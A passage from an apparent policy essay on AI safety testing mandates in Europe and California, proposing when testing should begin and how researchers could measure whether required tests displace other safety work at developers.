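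For models that developers plan to release, the code's safety chapter calls for assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life, and signatories commit to deciding whether to proceed with development as well as release. California requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. It doesn't require any particular test, but officials would at least know that a powerful unreleased model was in use.

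A better rule would require testing when a model is first used, inside or outside the company, or when it reaches a set level of training or ability before then. One advantage of the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations is that developers can tell in advance when they will cross it. A government could require a first round of tests at that point, before researchers give the model access to the company's own computers.

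### Nobody has measured displacement at AI developers

No study has yet measured how a testing mandate affects the care AI developers take in areas the tests don't cover. There has been little time for one, since European enforcement began only in August 2026. The effect is also hard to study because companies keep most of their staffing figures private, nearly all the leading developers are above the European threshold, and those developers were already running many of the required tests voluntarily.

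The most useful data would be how many staff and how much computing power each developer gives to required tests and to other safety work, before and after a rule takes effect. A before-and-after comparison alone could mislead, because other safety work might have grown without the rule. For example, a mandate might lead a company to raise its testing staff from 20 to 40, while its other safety staff fall from 60 to 55. If a similar company outside the law raised its other safety staff from 60 to 72 over the same period, the first company would probably have done so too. The mandate would then have displaced about 17 people, or 0.85 for each tester it added, even though the company's other safety staff fell by only five.

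Such a comparison needs companies that the law treats differently. California's revenue threshold could provide some, since a developer just below $500 million avoids duties that apply to one just above it, and New York's later starting date might provide others. These would mostly be smaller developers, whose staff may be even more stretched than those at OpenAI or Google. Researchers could also check whether an unusual number of models are trained with just under 10²⁵ operations, much as drug approvals cluster just before a deadline. That would show that developers were avoiding the rule, but not how they used the time they saved.

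Staff numbers don't show how good the work was, so researchers would also need test results. An evaluator could keep a private set of tests for dangers the mandate doesn't cover and run them on each developer's models from before and after the mandate. If models improved on the required tests but got worse on the private ones, as the nursing homes did on the aspects of care their report cards left out, that would be good evidence of displacement. The evaluator would have to allow for the newer models' greater abilities, which create dangers of their own. To see the effect of racing, it would help to know how many days passed between the end of training and release, and how many of those days outside testers had to test the model.

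The AI Office could collect much of this now, because it can demand documents and access to models. The act's confidentiality rules protect information about individual companies, but the office could publish industry totals or let approved researchers work with the records under the same rules. It would need to start soon, because figures from before August 2026 will get harder to reconstruct.
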